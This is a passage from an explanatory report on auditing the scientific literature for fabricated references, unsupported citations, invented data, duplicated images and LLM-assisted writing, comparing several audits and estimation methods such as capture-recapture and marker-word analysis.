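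Software retrieved the record for each identifier and compared it with the details in the citing paper. According to CIDRAP's account of the next steps, the team ran mismatched references through a series of filters to remove false alarms, then searched for the rest in PubMed, Crossref (a registry of DOIs), OpenAlex and Google Scholar. If any of these contained the cited work, the team classed the error as a wrong identifier. It classed a reference as fabricated only if all four searches failed to find the work.

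The team estimated the system's precision at 91%, so about 3,700 of the 4,046 references that it classed as fabricated should actually be fabricated. Retraction Watch reports that the validation used 500 records. It also quotes Ella Flemyng of Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence, as saying that "considerable details about the methods" were lacking. According to Practical Neurology, the researchers acknowledge that they did not estimate recall (sensitivity), so the share of fabricated references that the system missed is unknown.

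Most of the growth in the audit's rates had happened by the end of 2025. HealthDay reports that one paper in 458 was affected that year, about six times the share in 2023, and that the last quarter had 51.3 fabricated references per 10,000 papers, not far below the early-2026 rate. Over the whole period, review articles had 16.7 fabricated references per 10,000 papers and other papers had 10.6. Some cases looked like the work of paper mills. In one surgical journal, two authors were the core coauthors of 11 papers from 2025, which had 15 fabricated references in total, on subjects as different as gene-editing diagnostics and gut bacteria.

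Both teams found that the steep rise began in mid-2024. The Lancet team attributes the timing to publication delay, since a paper written with an LLM in 2023 would take months to reach PMC. But Zhao and colleagues found the same timing on preprint servers, where papers appear without waiting for peer review. They suggest that the cause was the arrival of AI search tools and research assistants that generate citations automatically. The teams' estimates of the size of the rise differ, but their methods have different weaknesses and still give the same date, which is good evidence that the rise is real.

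### Why the two audits disagree

If anything, the twentyfold gap understates the difference, because it compares Zhao and colleagues' estimate for August 2025 with the Lancet audit's highest rate, from early 2026. For all of 2025, the Lancet audit found fabricated references in one paper in 458. With about 1.5 fabricated references per affected paper and 39 verified references per paper, that is roughly 0.008% of references, about a thirtieth of Zhao and colleagues' 0.27%. Zhao and colleagues also estimate twice as many fabricated references for August 2025 alone as the Lancet audit found in just over three years.

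#### References without an identifier

The most promising explanation is that the Lancet audit excluded 28.5 million references. Badalova and Mayr describe the included references as those with "a DOI or PubMed ID", but HealthDay and Practical Neurology both report that the audit required a PubMed identifier. A non-existent paper has no PubMed identifier, so the audit could detect a fabricated reference only if the reference carried another paper's identifier.

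A reader commenting on the Retraction Watch article argued that few journals ask authors for PubMed identifiers and that publishers or PMC probably add them by automatic matching. If so, most fabricated references would match nothing and receive no identifier, so the audit would have excluded them. The commenter had searched reference lists for the placeholder names "J. Doe" and "J. Smith" and found more than 300 suspicious articles. One was a 2025 materials science paper with at least nine fabricated references whose DOIs did not work. The paper is not in PMC, so it can't be used to estimate the rate there, but the audit's method would have excluded references like these.

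A rough calculation shows that the exclusion could account for the whole gap. Zhao and colleagues' rate implies 270 fabrications per 100,000 references in PMC. About 77,000 of those references would have a PubMed identifier, and at the Lancet audit's early-2026 rate, 11 of these would be fabricated. The other 259 fabrications would have to be among the 23,000 references without an identifier, a rate of 1.1%. The two audits would be consistent if only about 4% of fabricated references have a PubMed identifier (or about 2%, using the Lancet audit's rate for 2025).

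Whether 4% is realistic depends on how references get their PubMed identifiers. In the mental health experiment by Linardon and colleagues, 21 of GPT-4o's 35 fabricated references had a DOI that led to a real but unrelated article. If publishers' software turns such DOIs into PubMed identifiers, far more than 4% of fabrications should have one, but 4% is plausible if the software searches by title. Checking 1,000 of the references the audit excluded, chosen at random from recent papers, would take little work and could settle the question. The sample should contain about 11 fabrications if the exclusion explains the gap, and most likely none if fabrications are as rare among the excluded references as among the rest.

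In Zhao and colleagues' data, the share of PMC papers with a few unmatched references rose by 1.4 percentage points, about four times the 0.36% of papers that the Lancet audit found affected in early 2026. This gap is much smaller than the gap per reference, which is some indirect evidence that the Lancet audit could detect only a few of the fabrications in each paper. Missing the rest would lower its per-paper figure less, because one detected fabrication is enough to count the paper. The comparison is loose, since the periods differ and some unmatched references are genuine.

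#### Fabrications that the filters removed

The Lancet audit may also have missed fabrications that did carry an identifier. False positives can't explain the twentyfold gap, since removing the reported 9% would only widen it. Missed fabrications could explain it, but to do so alone, the audit's filters and searches would have had to discard about 95% of the fabrications.

The audit could have missed some fabricated references when checking Google Scholar. If the team accepted any entry there as proof that a work exists, it would have passed fabricated references that Google Scholar had already picked up from a citing paper. Zhao and colleagues found that entries known only from reference lists became much more common after early 2024. The AI screening step could also have missed some, because it had to separate fabrications from formatting differences such as informally abbreviated titles.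 A fabricated title that closely resembles a real one could pass as such a difference. Zhao and colleagues also chose lenient rules, to err towards too low a count, so strictness alone would not explain why their estimate is higher.

#### Drift in the baseline

Zhao and colleagues' estimate would be too high if ordinary matching failures had become more common since 2022. To test this by hand, they had eight students search the internet, without LLM tools, for 100 unmatched references from each collection, all from the third quarter of 2025. If more frequent matching failures had caused the excess, most of these references would have been real. Instead, the plotted shares of fabricated references range from roughly 40% to 90%. In every collection, the share predicted from the baseline falls within the 95% interval of the hand check.

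This limits how much drift can explain. The unmatched rate must be at least as high as the excess, 0.27%. Even if only 40% of the unmatched PMC references were fabricated, the bottom of that range, at least 0.11% of all the references would be fabricated, more than seven times the Lancet audit's highest rate. The students may have missed some obscure or translated works, although the team had already removed rarely cited venues from the PMC sample. But nearly all of the students' "fabricated" verdicts would have to be wrong to bring the rate down to the Lancet audit's level.

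The Lancet audit's 0.014% is therefore best read as a minimum for biomedical papers. The true rate in PMC is probably closer to Zhao and colleagues' estimate, and the excluded references are the most likely reason for most of the difference.

### Audits with more checking by hand

The conference audit by Xu and colleagues, which did not depend on identifiers, covered 56,381 papers from eight leading AI and security conferences between 2020 and 2025. Research assistants checked each of the 2,530 flagged references at least twice. Besides the genuine references described earlier, they found 490 web pages and other non-academic sources, 136 real works with seriously wrong details, and 603 references they could not trace. The last two groups, totaling 739 "invalid" references, appeared in 604 papers. The share of papers with an invalid reference averaged 0.89% from 2020 to 2024 and rose to 1.61%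 in 2025.

In 2025, the share of papers with invalid references was 0.72 percentage points above the earlier average. At 1.2 invalid references per affected paper and 39 references per paper, this excess is about 0.02% of references. Zhao and colleagues' rate for arXiv is about seventeen times higher, so a large gap can appear even when an audit includes references without identifiers. Part of the gap may reflect the choice of papers, because leading conferences are selective and Zhao and colleagues found the lowest rates in the most highly cited tenth of journals. The search method may also contribute. When Xu and colleagues' software found no match in the databases, it searched the open web for the title, where a fabricated reference could pass as real if another page had repeated its title.

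Xu and colleagues checked for missed cases by examining 400 references that the software had accepted, and found no invalid ones. By the rule of three, up to 0.75% of the accepted references could still be invalid. That would be about 16,000 references, more than twenty times the number the audit found.

Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, studied all 17,842 papers from three major conferences on language processing (ACL, NAACL and EMNLP) in 2024 and 2025, including their workshops. Out of about 740,000 references, they considered only those that mentioned one of the field's own conferences or arXiv, and kept the 4,104, from 2,950 papers, whose titles matched nothing in four databases. They checked these by hand, stopping at the first fabrication in each paper, and found fabricated references in 20 papers from 2024 (0.28%) and 275 from 2025 (2.59%). At EMNLP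 in late 2025, 3.7% of papers were affected.

These figures are minimums, because a fabricated reference to a medical journal, for example, would not have become a candidate. The study also found that several suspicious references are much stronger evidence of fabrication than one. Only 5% of the papers with one candidate contained a fabrication, compared with 61% of those with four and all ten of those with nine or more.

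*Testing Our Foundations*, an audit of computing education research, used an even narrower filter. It started with 113,588 references from 5,225 publications since 2021. The auditors looked for discrepancies in the listed authors when a reference matched a record in the ACM Digital Library, a large computing archive. Of the 73,968 references that did not match, they followed up only the 904 that appeared to cite a computing education venue. They searched manually for 464 candidates and found 30 fabricated references in 14 papers, all from 2025 and 2026. At the field's main conference, the number of fabricated references rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026, when 2.3% of the papers contained at least one. The audit would have missed a fabricated reference to a psychology journal, so its count is also only a minimum.

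*Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, 2026) uses a broader definition that includes real titles with substantially wrong author lists. Its tool, RefChecker, compares references with several databases and then rechecks the unresolved ones by web search. One scan cost about four cents per paper. The paper reports that roughly one in twenty papers at NeurIPS 2025 and USENIX Security 2025 contained at least two probable fabrications.

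Xu and colleagues audited the same two conferences and found far fewer such papers. Their data include 5,725 papers from NeurIPS and USENIX Security in 2025. One in twenty of those would be about 286, but they found only 68 papers with two or more invalid references across all eight conferences and six years. Wrong author lists probably explain much of this difference, because Xu and colleagues compared only titles and would have missed them. False alarms from RefChecker may explain some of the rest. It flagged about half of the sound references in Badalova and Mayr's test, although they counted every type of error it reported, while Russinovich and colleagues count only the most serious ones.

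*Hallucinated citations are polluting the scientific literature. What can be done?* (2026), an investigation by Nature's news team, sampled a much wider range of publications, covering journal papers, books and conference proceedings from 2025. The team worked with Grounded AI, a British company that sells reference screening to publishers, whose tool checked references against scholarly databases and the web. Nature concluded that at least tens of thousands of publications from that year probably contain invalid references generated by AI. At the Lancet audit's rate for 2025, even 20,000 affected publications would require more than nine million publications in total, so Nature's estimate also suggests that the Lancet rate is too low for the literature as a whole.

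The next table compares the audits that give a rate. If a study gives a figure only for affected papers, the share of references is calculated from its other figures.

| Audit | Literature | Checking by hand | Share of papers affected | Share of references fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Four collections, 2020 to August 2025 | 100 unmatched references per collection | Rise of 2 to 23 points | 0.21% to 1.91% (August 2025) |
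| Lancet audit | PMC, 2023 to early 2026 | Validation on 500 records | 0.36% (early 2026) | 0.014% (early 2026) |
| Xu and colleagues | Eight AI and security conferences, 2020 to 2025 | All 2,530 flagged references and 400 others | 1.61% (2025) | About 0.05% (2025) |
| Sakai and colleagues | Three language-processing conferences, 2024 and 2025 | Candidates in 2,950 papers, up to the first fabrication | 2.59% (2025) | At least 0.06% (2025) |
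| *Testing Our Foundations* | Computing education, 2021 to early 2026 | 464 candidates | 2.3% (main conference, 2026) | 0.03% (whole period) |

The audits in which people confirmed each fabrication found lower rates per reference than Zhao and colleagues did, partly because the audits covered different papers and partly because people could confirm only what the software had flagged. A baseline estimate avoids that limit because it counts every new unmatched reference without requiring proof that any particular one is fabricated.

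### What the checks miss

Title searches miss fabrications that use a real title. In the computing education audit, 17 of the 30 fabricated references combined a real title with false authors, and some also had a false venue or year. One credits a well-known paper on AI code generation to three prominent researchers who did not write it, and gives the correct DOI. The searches by Zhao and colleagues and by Xu and colleagues would accept all 17. The Lancet audit would find the titles in a database and, at most, record a wrong identifier.

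If fabrications everywhere had the same mix as in the computing education audit, title-based counts would miss more than half of them. Zhao and colleagues think the missed cases are few compared with the non-existent titles they counted. The audit may well overstate the share that title-based counts miss, because it checked for wrong authors in every reference that matched an ACM record but followed up only a small fraction of the references that did not match.

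Comparing authors as well as titles would catch these references, but it also produces false alarms. The computing education auditors examined 828 references whose authors did not seem to match the ACM record. Of these, 188 were acceptable variants of a real reference. In another 229, the printed paper was correct and the archive's data were wrong. For example, "Chesñevar" had become "Ches nevar". Audits that use structured reference lists, including both studies of PMC, are vulnerable to the same kind of data error.

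Some untraceable works look real because several papers cite them. Xu and colleagues found a 2024 security paper that cites an article on using thermal maps to detect malicious circuits. Google Scholar lists the article, and the same group of researchers has cited it repeatedly, but the journal's archive doesn't contain it, and the cited volume and page numbers don't fit that year's issues. Xu and colleagues suspect it may be an internal or restricted document. A check that relies on Google Scholar entries couldn't distinguish a real but restricted document from a fabricated reference that authors had copied from one another.

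Many false alarms come from the choice of databases. HalluCiteChecker, one of the five tools that Badalova and Mayr tested, searches only copies of arXiv and two computer science catalogues, so it can't confirm most medical papers. HalRef is designed for PDFs in the ACL conference format. Detectors of AI-written text can't replace these tools because they don't look up references.

Asking a language model to judge whether references are valid also works poorly. Xu and colleagues gave 100 references, half of them valid, to 13 models with web search enabled. The models were right 38% of the time on average, which is worse than random guessing. ERNIE did best at 56%, but only because it rejected nearly everything, including 44 of the 50 valid references. These were 2025 models, and newer ones may do better.

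A citation to a real paper also passes all of these checks when the paper does not make the claim it is cited for. Zhao and colleagues consider such miscitations more common than citations to non-existent works and much harder to detect.

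## Auditing papers for false claims, invented data and fake images

A program can look up a cited paper's title in seconds, but someone has to read the paper to find out whether it supports the claim. Invented data are even harder to recognise, because made-up averages can look just like real ones, and an auditor may need every patient's measurements to tell them apart. Proving that a paper contains an error doesn't show whether AI caused it. Scientists misquoted sources, miscalculated and faked results long before ChatGPT, and Nature's *AI agents are checking the scientific literature* (2026) reports that AI tools are finding faults in decades-old papers. To estimate how many errors AI has added, auditors have to examine recent papers and papers from before 2023 in the same way.

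### How a sample audit works

Expert reading is slow, so auditors examine a random sample of papers from a defined population, such as all the clinical trials that certain journals published in 2021 and 2025. Two examiners judge each paper separately, without knowing its year or each other's verdicts. The year is hidden because someone who expects AI errors in recent papers will look harder for them, but the reference list can reveal it.

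The usual measure of agreement between examiners is kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If two examiners each rejected 17% of claims at random, they would still agree 72% of the time (0.17² + 0.83²). Kappa is 0 when examiners agree only as often as chance predicts and 1 when they always agree. Finally, the auditors calculate the excess over the baseline set by the older papers. Few audits have followed all these steps, and the best-known ones predate ChatGPT.

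### Duplicated images

For *The Prevalence of Inappropriate Image Duplication in Biomedical Research Publications* (2016), Bik, Casadevall and Fang inspected 20,621 papers from 40 journals, published between 1995 and 2014. All of them mentioned the Western blot, a technique that shows proteins as dark bands. Bik searched every paper for photographs reused as the results of different experiments. The two coauthors reviewed the suspicious papers, and a paper counted only if all three agreed, which they did for 90% of those reviewed. They found 782 papers with duplicated images (3.8%). In 29% of these, an image appeared twice unchanged, which could be a mistake. In the rest, someone had shifted, rotated, mirrored or altered the image.

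This procedure guards against false alarms, but it couldn't catch problems Bik had missed, because the coauthors saw only what she had flagged. The sample also wasn't random. Two fifths of the papers came from one journal, PLoS One, and for most of the other journals the team took the first 40 to 50 search results for each year. The choice of journals strongly affects the estimate, since the rate ranged from 0.3% at the Journal of Cell Biology, which inspects images before publication, to 12.4% at the International Journal of Oncology.

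The measured rate also depends on what counts as a duplicate. A smaller audit reported duplicated images in 24.2% of 120 papers from three cancer journals. Bik and colleagues screened 427 papers from the same journals and reported a rate of 6.8%. They did not consider it wrong to show the same experiment twice, as many of the smaller audit's cases did. *High prevalence of articles with image-related problems in animal studies*, an audit of research on bleeding around the brain, found problems in 40% of papers and lists earlier audits with rates from 4% to over 25%.

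Bik and colleagues also found that the rate was below 2% until 2002, jumped to 3.6% in 2003 and then stayed near or above 4%. Image-editing software may have caused the rise, but older figures also had lower resolution, which could have hidden duplicates. Generative AI could distort a comparison in the opposite direction, because a model can produce a new image for every supposed experiment. A search for duplicates would miss most of these images, so the measured rate could fall while the number of fakes rose.

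The American Society for Microbiology, in *ASM incorporates Imagetwin to address image duplication and preserve scientific accuracy*, warns that paper mills already use AI-generated figures. AI-image detectors are not yet a good substitute for inspection by hand. *SciFigDetect* (2026) notes that existing tests of these detectors use portraits, natural scenes and everyday objects, while scientific figures contain a lot of text and follow strict conventions. Its own test on generated scientific figures found a large gap in the detectors' performance.

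### Invented data in clinical trials

The strongest evidence that auditors need raw data comes from the journal Anaesthesia. Carlisle (2020), in *False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia*, assessed 526 trials submitted between February 2017 and March 2020. Carlisle, an editor at the journal, had a spreadsheet of each patient's measurements for 153 of them. Carlisle coloured the cells by value, plotted the columns to find repeated sequences, looked for impossible values and recalculated the reported results. Carlisle found false data in 67 of these 153 trials (44%), but in only 6 (2%) of the 373 trials without a spreadsheet.

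The two groups weren't identical, because Carlisle at first requested spreadsheets only for suspicious trials. From 2019 the journal routinely requested them from the countries that submitted the most manuscripts, and the rate was still 43% (59 of 137). The early selection of suspicious trials therefore explains little of the difference, though the choice of countries may explain some of it. If the groups were otherwise alike, an audit without raw data would find about one in twenty of the affected trials.

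"False data" here includes copied tables and wrong calculations as well as fabrication. Carlisle considered 43 trials (8% of all submissions) so badly flawed that a journal would have had to retract them, and called these "zombies". He made all these judgements alone, knew who the authors were and trusted them less if they had submitted a zombie trial before. He acknowledges that this could have magnified a bias against certain countries. Some false data was also missed. The journal published one trial before Carlisle asked for its spreadsheet, whose 536 rows contained copied segments that showed up only after sorting by age, height and weight.

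Bramley, Hulman and Wanstall (2024), in *Risk of bias and problematic trials*, re-examined 209 of the later submissions. All 35 trials that would have warranted retraction were among the 138 with raw data. These 35 came from single centres and tended to have fewer authors, but nothing in the manuscripts reliably distinguished them from the others. Since 84% of the manuscripts included no offer to share data, an auditor of published trials usually can't repeat Carlisle's checks.

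Some reviewers use trustworthiness checklists instead. *Publishers' Response to Post‐Publication Concerns About Clinical Research in Women's Health* describes one that assessors used to reject 95 of 374 trials (25%) in 18 reviews of pregnancy and childbirth research. But a trial can fail a checklist without being fabricated.

These trials at Anaesthesia all predate ChatGPT, so they could serve as a baseline for a later audit. But the checks work partly because people who invent data by hand tend to copy and paste. *Protocol for the development of a tool (INSPECT-SR)* describes a trial of ivermectin for COVID-19 whose spreadsheet contained repeating blocks of data. A model or a short program could generate values without such blocks, and the same checks would miss more fabrications.

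### References that do not support the claim

Researchers have audited cited claims since the 1980s, and their work provides the best baseline for any of these errors. Baethge and Jergas (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, combined 46 studies that compared 32,074 claims with their sources. They found that 16.9% of the claims were wrong in some way (95% interval 14.1% to 20.0%), and 8.0% seriously misrepresented the source. A typical minor error was a reference to "42 patients" when the source described 42 abscesses in 40 patients. A serious one was a firm statement about memory in Korsakoff's syndrome that cited sources that never mentioned the condition. The claims dated from 1984 to 2022, and the error rate showed no trend.

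Examiners agreed fairly well, with an average kappa of 0.73 in the seven studies that reported it. At an error rate of 17%, this means they gave the same verdict on about 92% of claims. Whether errors were divided by the number of claims or the number of references had a larger effect on the error rate. *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015) had put the rate at 25.4%, based on 28 studies. The newer analysis estimated the number of claims in studies that reported only the number of references, because papers often cite the same reference for several claims. This lowered the rate for the same 28 studies to 17.0%.

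With a baseline this high, an effect of AI would be hard to detect. An audit would need about 2,600 claims from each period for an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 17% to 20%. Zhao and colleagues estimated that fabricated references in PMC rose by 0.27 percentage points above the baseline. Detecting a rise of that size in unsupported claims would take about 300,000 claims from each period, roughly ten times as many as all 46 studies examined. A new audit also can't show a rise just by comparing its result with the pooled 16.9%. Individual studies differ so much that Baethge and Jergas would expect the next one to find anything from 5% to 46%, even if nothing had changed.

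Only software could check that many claims. *BibAgent* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that finds the passages of the cited paper closest to the claim and uses a small language model to test whether they support or contradict it. Unclear cases go to a larger model. If the cited paper is behind a paywall, the system compares the claim with how other papers describe the same source, and gives no verdict if fewer than six such papers are available. It sorts errors into five kinds: untraceable or misattributed sources, invalid sources such as retracted papers, distorted content, findings stretched beyond the setting they came from, and overstated evidence. A database search for missing titles could detect only some errors of the first kind.

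To test BibAgent, the researchers had a language model write 25 false citing sentences for each of 254 papers, 6,350 in all, which a second model and human experts then checked. Given the full text, BibAgent identified and correctly explained 80% to 100% of the errors, depending on the model it ran on. For paywalled sources, the range was 54% to 80%, on the easier cases only. These figures are generous because one correct answer in three attempts was enough. Every test case was a miscitation, so the figures measure sensitivity and do not show how often BibAgent rejects sound references. Natural errors may also be subtler than those written for a test, a limitation that *RefVerifier* (2026) points out in another test set.

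Specificity matters less here than it does for fabricated references, because unsupported claims are so common. If 17% of claims were wrong, a checker with 95% sensitivity and 90% specificity would have 66% precision. The greater difficulty is deciding what counts as support. *Understanding before verifying* (2026) counts a citation as a major error if the source covers a related topic but never states the claim. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) uses a scale that includes "weakly supported" and "partially supported". According to *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026), automated checkers often give different verdicts on the same passage.

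Coverage is also limited. The system in *Auditing AI peer reviewers* checks at most ten statements per paper, and only against sources it can download from arXiv. No citation checker can assess a false statement without a reference. BibAgent could in principle check most of a paper's cited claims, but Li and colleagues have tested how well it detects errors and have not used it to estimate how common errors are in the literature.

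### Counting errors with a language model

In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) did estimate how common a different kind of error is. They drew 2,500 papers at random from two machine learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICLR, and a journal, TMLR. One copy of OpenAI's GPT-5 searched each paper for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas, miscalculations and contradictions between text and tables, and a second copy removed false alarms. The checker flagged an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper and at least one in 99.2% of the papers. Slightly more than half of the flagged mistakes were mathematical.

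To test the checker, human experts reviewed 316 mistakes it had flagged in 60 papers and confirmed 263, a precision of 83%. The researchers also planted 90 mistakes in copies of their own papers, and the checker caught 60% of them. If both figures hold for the whole sample, the true average is about 6.5 mistakes per paper (4.66 × 0.83 / 0.60). This correction is rough because the 60 papers all had at least one flag for a potentially serious mistake, and planted mistakes may be easier or harder to find than natural ones. Most of the mistakes were minor. The checker's rating of whether a confirmed mistake was serious matched the experts' rating in 86% of cases (kappa = 0.66).

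The average rose from 3.8 flagged mistakes per NeurIPS paper in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025, and from 4.1 per ICLR paper in 2018 to 5.2 in 2025. Unless ordinary mistakes became rarer, AI can explain at most the increase, which is 2.1 mistakes per NeurIPS paper and 1.1 per ICLR paper, and it may explain much less. Submissions to ICLR grew from 1,013 in 2018 to 19,619 in 2026, and the researchers mention deadline pressure and overworked reviewers as sources of error. They ruled out another explanation, longer appendices, by repeating the NeurIPS analysis on the first ten pages of each paper, where mistakes also increased. But they did not measure which authors had used AI. Even a link between AI use and mistakes would not show that AI caused the mistakes, since rushed authors may be more likely both to use a chatbot and to make errors.

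The checker also had no search tool, so it could detect a false statement about the outside world only if GPT-5 had learned the correct fact in training. It caught one such error in a paper that gave the size of a dataset as 30 million pairs instead of 0.3 million. It would miss invented results that were consistent with each other. The method finds perhaps 60% of the mistakes that are visible within a paper, but very little invented data.

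### Leftover chatbot phrases

Some authors paste a chatbot's reply into a manuscript without removing the parts addressed to them. *Academ-AI* (2024) collects such cases by searching Google Scholar for phrases like "as an AI language model", "certainly, here are" and "regenerate response", a button label in early versions of ChatGPT. Someone then checks each hit, since a paper about chatbots may legitimately contain the same phrases.

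A leftover chatbot phrase is much better evidence of AI involvement than a wrong formula or an unsupported claim, but the text around it may be accurate. Searching for these phrases also finds only a tiny part of the problem, because it detects a paper only if the chatbot produced a telltale phrase and every author, reviewer and editor missed it. A decline in hits would not show that AI use had fallen, since chatbots may have changed their wording or authors may have learned to remove such phrases.

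### Estimating the unseen total from two searches

If two searches cover the same papers, the overlap between their results can give an estimate of how many cases both missed. Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. They catch, tag and release some, then see how many of the next catch have tags. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) describes its use in software inspection, where each inspector's list of defects is a catch. Loe and Jensen (2015) used it in *Citation Analysis with Mark-and-Recapture* to judge how complete the bibliographies of literature reviews are.

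Suppose one search flags 200 papers with invented data, another flags 150, and 60 papers are on both lists. The second search found 60 of the first search's 200 papers, or 30%. If it found 30% of all such papers, its 150 papers imply a total of 500:

estimated total = (first search × second search) / overlap = 200 × 150 / 60 = 500

Together the searches flagged 290 different papers, so an estimated 210 remain undetected. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) notes that the method requires the number of items that both inspectors found, which can't be calculated from their two totals alone.

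*Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) explains that the calculation assumes every affected paper is equally likely to be caught. Real fabrications range from crude to subtle, and most searches catch the crude ones more easily. The next example has 1,000 affected papers. The first search finds 60% of the crude cases and 10% of the subtle ones, and the second finds 45% and 7.5%.

| Fabrication | Papers | First search | Second search | Both |
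|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crude | 200 | 120 | 90 | 54 |
| Subtle | 800 | 80 | 60 | 6 |
| Total | 1,000 | 200 | 150 | 60 |

The totals are the same as before, so the estimate is again 500, half the true number. The 95% interval, about 420 to 580, doesn't reflect this error. Both searches found the same crude cases, so the overlap is large and each search looks more thorough than it is. Applying the formula to each row separately gives the right answers, 200 and 800, but only if the auditors can tell crude cases from subtle ones and both searches find some of each.

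Different AI checkers miss some of the same errors. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran 11 AI review systems on them. The best system caught 71 and the worst 30. If the systems had missed errors independently, all 11 would have missed about one error in 6,500. Instead, they all missed seven of the 100. All seven were omissions, such as a deleted statement that the authors had reported every measure. Capture-recapture can't count errors like these, because they never appear on any list. Two searches are more informative if they use different methods, such as a language model reading the papers and a statistician examining the raw data.

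False alarms, by contrast, make the estimate too high. When ecologists identify animals from genetic samples, a lab error can create a "ghost" animal that never turns up again, which adds to the count but not to the overlap. If 50 of the 200 papers and 30 of the 150 were false alarms, and none of these were among the 60 on both lists, the correct estimate would be 150 × 120 / 60 = 300, not 500. Auditors therefore have to confirm the flagged papers before they apply the formula.

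## Estimating AI-written text from word frequencies and detectors

Invented data may leave no visible sign in a paper, but a language model that drafts or edits a paper usually changes the text's vocabulary. Researchers use these changes to estimate how much of the literature was written with a language model's help. Their estimates for recent papers range from 12% to 89%, and all of them measure help with writing, not fabrication.

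### Marker words

*Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues, 2025) searched 15.1 million PubMed abstracts from 2010 to 2024 for marker words, which models use more often than people did. For each word, the study extended the trend from 2021 to 2022 in a straight line to 2024 and compared the result with the word's actual frequency. "Delves" appeared in 28 times as many abstracts as expected. The share of abstracts containing "potential", which was already common, was 5.2 percentage points higher than expected. Earlier surges in vocabulary followed events and consisted mostly of subject words, such as "ebola", "zika" and "lockdown". The 379 style words that surged in 2024 were mostly verbs and adjectives that fit any topic, so a change in what researchers study can't explain them.

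If the share of abstracts containing "potential" is 5.2 percentage points higher than expected, LLMs must have processed at least 5.2% of abstracts. Combining words raises this minimum. The share containing at least one of 291 rare marker words was 13.6 points higher than expected, and the gap for a separate set of ten common words was 13.4 points. Kobak and colleagues averaged the two and concluded that LLMs had processed at least 13.5% of 2024 abstracts.

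The true share can be much higher, as a short derivation shows. Let q be the share of documents that contain a certain word, and b the share that an LLM helped to write. The word appears in a share p_human of the unassisted documents and a share p_LLM of the assisted ones. Then

q = (1 − b) × p_human + b × p_LLM

and solving for b gives

b = (q − p_human) / (p_LLM − p_human)

Nobody knows p_LLM, but it can't exceed 1. Replacing it with 1 makes the denominator as large as possible and gives a lower bound:

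b ≥ (q − p_human) / (1 − p_human)

Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, illustrate this with the word "these", which appeared in 50% of biomedical abstracts in December 2025. The trend from 2018 to 2022 predicted 33%. The gap is 17 points, but the lower bound on the share of LLM-assisted abstracts is 0.17 / 0.67, or 25%. The gap is smaller because it leaves out assisted abstracts that would have contained "these" anyway. The true share may be far higher than 25%. If 70% of assisted abstracts contained "these", it would be 0.17 / 0.37, or 46%.

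The bound is close to the true share when almost every assisted document contains at least one marker from the set. A large set achieves this, but many human-written documents then contain a marker too, so the denominator shrinks and small errors in p_human change the result more. In the set that Holzwarth and colleagues used to compare countries, 83% of full papers contained a marker in 2022 and 95% did in 2025. The formula gives a bound of 69% if 84% of the 2025 papers would have contained a marker without AI, and 50% if 90% would have.

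Holzwarth and colleagues therefore discarded sets with a standard error above 2.5 points and took the highest bound among the rest as their estimate. In a simulation, this procedure came within two points of the true share. But the simulation drew its human-written texts from the same word frequencies before and after LLMs arrived, so it checked the arithmetic without testing the extrapolation.

They applied the procedure to 1.2 million open-access papers in PMC and estimated that the share with some LLM assistance rose from 19% in 2023 to 52% in 2024 and 77% in 2025, with 89% in December 2025. For abstracts alone, their 2024 estimate was 31%, more than twice the minimum of 13.5% from the earlier study. Most of that difference probably comes from the method, since both studies covered biomedical abstracts and used the same list of markers.

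*Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* (Gray, 2025) used a simpler calculation on all research fields. Gray searched the full texts in Dimensions, a large database of publications, for papers with at least two of eight markers, such as "crucial" and "pivotal". Gray took the fastest annual growth between 2017 and 2022 as the normal rate and found about 731,000 surplus papers in 2024, or 12% of all papers that year. To check that the surplus did not come from the database indexing more full texts, Gray also searched for papers with two of the words "red", "blue" and "yellow", which LLMs are not expected to overuse, and found no surplus.

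### Mixture models

A mixture model estimates p_LLM instead of setting it to 1. This requires examples of LLM-assisted text, which researchers have obtained in two ways.

In *Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues used a model to generate examples of AI-written text. The model summarised a human-written paragraph as an outline and then wrote a new paragraph from the outline, so that the two versions had nearly the same content. The team calculated how often each word appeared in human and in generated sentences, then looked for the proportions of the two that made the sentences in recent papers most probable.

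In tests on mixtures with a known share of generated text, the estimates were off by less than 3.5 percentage points. For September 2024, the method estimated that an LLM had substantially modified 22.5% of the sentences in computer science abstracts on arXiv, compared with 8.9% in a group of Nature journals and 7.7% in mathematics. About 2 to 3 points of each figure are probably false alarms, because the method gave estimates of that size for November 2022. Asking an LLM only to proofread abstracts raised the estimate by about one point, so the method mostly measures rewriting and drafting.

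The results depend on how closely the generated examples resemble the text that authors get from LLMs. Holzwarth and colleagues note that two mixture studies of computer science abstracts from early 2024 produced estimates of 35% and 18%, and attribute the difference to the prompts and models used.

Saad and Ting (2026), in *More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance*, used 392 papers whose authors declared that they had used a model, instead of generated examples. They had to distinguish these declarations from acknowledgments of the Gemini telescopes and colleagues named Claude. The declared papers used marker words at 2.6 to 6.8 times the rate of pre-2020 papers, while neutral words such as "galaxy" and "redshift" were only 1.05 to 1.2 times as frequent.

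Saad and Ting then modelled the number of marker words in 207,111 astronomy papers, accounting for paper length. They estimated that 20% of papers were LLM-assisted in 2024, 54% in 2025 (95% interval 46% to 62%) and 87% in the first half of 2026 (77% to 95%). The declared papers are essential because a mixture model will always find two groups, and something has to establish that one of them is assisted writing. When the model was run without them on the neutral words, which have nothing to do with LLMs, it still classed 57% of papers as assisted.

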